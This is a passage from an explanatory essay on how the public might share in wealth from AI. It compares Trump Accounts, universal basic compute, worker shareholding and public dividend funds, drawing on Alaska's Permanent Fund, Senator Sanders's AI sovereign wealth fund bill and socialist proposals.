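| Universal basic compute | An AI company or the state | Nobody, because people get computing time and not shares | Yes, in Sam Altman's version | A company's gift or a government purchase |
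| Worker shareholding | Employees, or a trust on their behalf | Employees or the trustee | Often only when they leave | Part of their pay, a loan or new shares |

The United States created individual accounts for children, called "Trump Accounts", in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-cost funds that track American share prices, and generally nobody can withdraw it before the year the child turns 18.

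If shares return 5 percent a year after inflation, the $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the age of 18. A child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year would have about $143,000 by then. The accounts give many children their first capital, but they do little for someone who can't find work, since $2,400 would earn about $100 a year. They may also widen the gap between rich and poor children.

Universal basic compute would give people computing power instead of shares or money. In Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, Altman describes it as everybody getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, sell or donate. The value of that slice depends on whether it is a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed share of the total. Suppose everyone gets 1,000 hours a year on an AI chip that rents for $2 an hour. Those hours are worth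 $2,000, but only $200 if the rent drops to 20 cents. If people instead own a fixed share of all chips, and the number of chips grows tenfold as the rent falls, each person gets 10,000 hours, which are still worth $2,000.

Few people could use thousands of hours of computing, so most would sell them and end up with a cash payment that changes with the price of chips. The company running the machines could also change the terms, and the holders would have no vote. Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes like this could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations. Basic compute looks like the weakest of the four as protection against the feudal scenario.

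Worker shareholding has a different problem, because people get shares only through their jobs. In a typical American employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds the company's shares and employees cash out after they leave. Suppose a call centre with 1,000 employee-owners replaces 900 of them with AI. The 900 get the value of their shares once, while the remaining 100 own a business that may be far more profitable. People who never worked there get nothing. If competitors with better AI bankrupt the call centre instead, its employees lose both their jobs and the savings they held in its shares.

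### How large a public fund would have to be

A fund that pays out everything it earns keeps its size but falls behind a growing economy. If the dividend is to stay at the same share of national income, the fund has to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the economy:

fund as a multiple of national income = dividend's share of national income ÷ (return − growth)

With a return of 5 percent after inflation and growth of 2 percent, the fund can pay out 3 percent of its value each year. If the government pays in a constant share of national income and pays no dividends until the fund is large enough, the wait is:

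years = ln(1 + dividend ÷ yearly contribution) ÷ ln(1 + return − growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the dividend and contribution are both shares of national income. For the United States, this gives:

| Yearly dividend per person | Fund needed, as a multiple of national income | Fund needed today | Years if the government pays in 2% of national income | Years if it pays in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
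| $1,000 | 0.35 | $11 trillion | 14 | 7 |
| $12,000 | 4.3 | $136 trillion | 68 | 43 |
| $30,000 | 10.6 | $340 trillion | 96 | 68 |

Someone who loses a job to AI in 2030 can't wait until 2098 for $12,000 a year. A fund of $136 trillion would also be worth far more than all the companies on the American stock market combined, so AI would have to make capital much more valuable before any fund could pay that dividend. If average income rose fivefold and the dividend stayed at $12,000, a fund worth about 85 percent of one year's national income would be enough, though recipients would be poor compared with everyone else.

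A government could build a fund faster by taking shares in companies than by saving. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes an earlier proposal by Altman that companies above a certain size pay an annual tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares. If the fund never sold any, it would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. The fund grows faster because existing shareholders give up part of what they own, so they would probably resist it more than a small tax on everyone.

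### Stakes that people cannot sell

Imas favours a fund that pays dividends, but only if people can't sell their stakes. Otherwise some would cash out because of a bad decision, an emergency or a scam, and be left with neither wages nor capital income. Growiec and colleagues add that nobody should be able to accumulate other people's stakes, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

Russia's privatization in the 1990s supports them. From 1992, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs immediately for very little, often because inflation was destroying their savings and they needed cash. Others put them into investment funds that collapsed. Within a few years, a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, though they got some of the most valuable companies through rigged auctions rather than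 by buying vouchers.

Imas concedes that a ban on selling is somewhat paternalistic, and it can do harm. Suppose a stake pays $1,000 a year and would sell for $20,000. Its owner owes $20,000 on a credit card at 20 percent interest, or $4,000 a year. Selling the stake to clear the debt would leave the owner $3,000 a year better off, but the ban prevents it. The usual reply is that someone who sells at age 20 may need public support at 60, so other people have an interest in the decision too. A law could reasonably let people borrow against a few years of dividends but bar them from giving up the rest.

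Shareholders also sometimes choose to keep a ban on selling their shares. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating corporations owned by about 80,000 of them. Most received 100 shares, which they could not sell for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and they have generally kept it. Children born after 1971 did not automatically get shares. A scheme meant to last has to keep creating stakes for newborns, or take back the stakes of people who die.

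### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska has run the longest test of a fund that pays everyone a dividend. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982, nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. Residents cannot sell their claim to future dividends, and they lose it if they leave the state. A board appointed by the governor manages the investments, so Alaskans do not vote the fund's shares. Norway's fund helps pay for public services and does not pay individual dividends.

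Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less but that spending from the dividend created jobs in local businesses. This is better evidence about a permanent payment than a three-year trial, though the dividend, at one or two thousand dollars a year, is too little to live on.

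#### The veto of 2016

For more than 30 years, a formula in state law set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average earnings. Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the legislature approved a transfer of about $1.36 billion for dividends in 2016, and Governor Bill Walker's veto cut it to $696 million. Each Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000.

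Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends in advance, without passing it through the yearly budget. Alaska's constitution generally forbids committing revenue in advance, and the court ruled that the amendment made no exception for dividends. It held that the fund's income is "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", as quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The formula stayed in the law, but governors and legislators no longer had to follow it.

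They have mostly not followed it since. A 2018 law lets the state draw about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and a larger dividend leaves less of that money for schools and other services. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year on a promise of full dividends, but the legislature would not pay for them. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill that would create a similar fund for AI, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

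Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature again set the dividend at $1,000 in 2026 and added $200 for energy costs. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund had reached $91.9 billion and that the year's $3.8 billion transfer supplied roughly two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely. The fund was worth about $153,000 for each dividend recipient, so the $1,200 payment was less than 1 percent of a recipient's notional share.

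Alaskans do get something for the rest, because their state has neither an income tax nor a general sales tax. But this doesn't benefit the same people as the dividend. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families. A $1,000 cut takes 5 percent of a $20,000 income and half a percent of a $200,000 income.

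#### Whether the dividend was safer than a benefit

The yearly payment has proved about as easy to cut as an ordinary benefit. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of Alaskan voters rejected using the fund's earnings for government, but the vote didn't prevent it. The principal has been much safer, because politicians can't spend it unless voters agree to amend the constitution. A later legislature can therefore still restore the dividend, whereas a government that cancels a tax-funded basic income leaves no comparable fund behind.

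Even the protected principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund can slowly lose value to inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that for a second year the state moved none of the fund's earnings into the principal to offset inflation. If prices rise 3.5 percent a year and the state adds nothing, the principal loses almost 30 percent of its buying power in ten years, unless its investments gain value or new oil money arrives.

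Alaska could have written the dividend into its constitution along with the fund. Accounts in people's own names might be more secure, since American courts treat them as private property. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, which Congress can change. But governments short of money have also taken private accounts. Argentina nationalized its private pension system in 2008, and Hungary pressed nearly all its roughly three million pension savers to hand their accounts to the state in 2010 and 2011.

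### Proposals for owning AI

Altman's move from basic income to ownership had begun by 2021, when he proposed the 2.5 percent levy in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Years later he said that he no longer believed in basic income "as much as I once did", a remark Weeks quotes. The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In the passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the first money would come from, and offers citizens returns but not votes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

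Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, is far more specific. It covers companies with over $200 million in yearly revenue from AI services, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who owned 10 percent would be left with 5 percent. If the company later issued 10 million shares to its staff, it would have to give the government 10 million more.

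The bill also addresses the special shares that many founders use to keep control. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founders' shares with ten votes each. If the government received 110 million new ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 35 percent of the votes. Under the bill, it would receive half of each kind of share, and so half the votes.

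A seven-member commission would cast those votes and choose directors. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare, even if that reduced profit. The commission could block decisions that hurt the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Sanders's office.

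Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American about $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). That matches a payout of 5 percent, but the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. It allows Congress to appropriate up to 5 percent of the fund each year, less costs, for direct payments and for things like health care and housing. Congress could therefore reduce the payments to spend more on services, as Alaska's legislature has done.

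The fund could also be short of cash to distribute, because the bill bars payments that would require it to sell shares, and many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The commission could press them to pay more, but that would leave them less to invest.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. For example, a government that owned half of a $1 trillion company would lose $50 billion by adopting a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10 percent.

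The Trump administration has discussed a looser plan in which AI companies would donate shares to start a public fund, an idea Altman first pitched to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a version that would put AI shares into Trump Accounts. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports giving the public a stake and prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, Tom's Hardware reports. The administration had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. With a donation, the companies would largely decide how much the public gets, and they might expect favours in return.

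### Whether owning shares is enough

Many socialists would say that dividends leave the important decisions in the same hands. Whoever runs the machines decides what they make and whom they serve, and can use that power to change the rules about dividends. On this view, the public has to control production. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) imagines a future in which machines do the work and everyone shares what they produce. A very high tax on capital income could also share the proceeds, but Growiec and colleagues expect that the few people who still owned the capital would have a strong incentive to hide it and lobby for smaller payments.

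Alaska supports part of this objection. Its residents own the fund in name, yet a governor could halve their dividend with a veto. But the state already controlled the fund completely. Alaskans lacked an enforceable right against their own government, and more state control would not have given them one. The Soviet government owned nearly all the country's factories in the people's name, and Soviet citizens had very little say over their pay or what the factories made. State control of AI could be worse, because a government that owned all the machines would not need its citizens' labour.

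The economist John Roemer tried to avoid both kinds of concentrated power in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Under his plan, every adult would receive an equal number of coupons, which they could exchange for shares in companies but never for cash. They would collect dividends while they lived, and the shares would return to the state when they died. Companies would still compete for profit. Roemer argued that this would change politics, because large shareholders now gain enough from things like pollution to make fighting for them worthwhile, and under his plan nobody would own that much.

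Sweden tried to shift control of companies gradually. In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to union-run funds. If a company's annual profits were 10 percent of its value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Business owners marched against the plan in Stockholm in 1983. The government introduced a much weaker version the next year, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. Owners fought the plan much harder than they usually fight taxes, presumably because it threatened their control as well as their income.

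Full control of production therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient to protect people. They would be better protected if they had a constitutional right to the dividend and could elect the board that votes their shares, as the shareholders of Alaska Native corporations elect theirs. Most people might not vote in an ordinary year, but they could remove a board that sided with the companies against them. These rights would still depend on the government obeying the courts.
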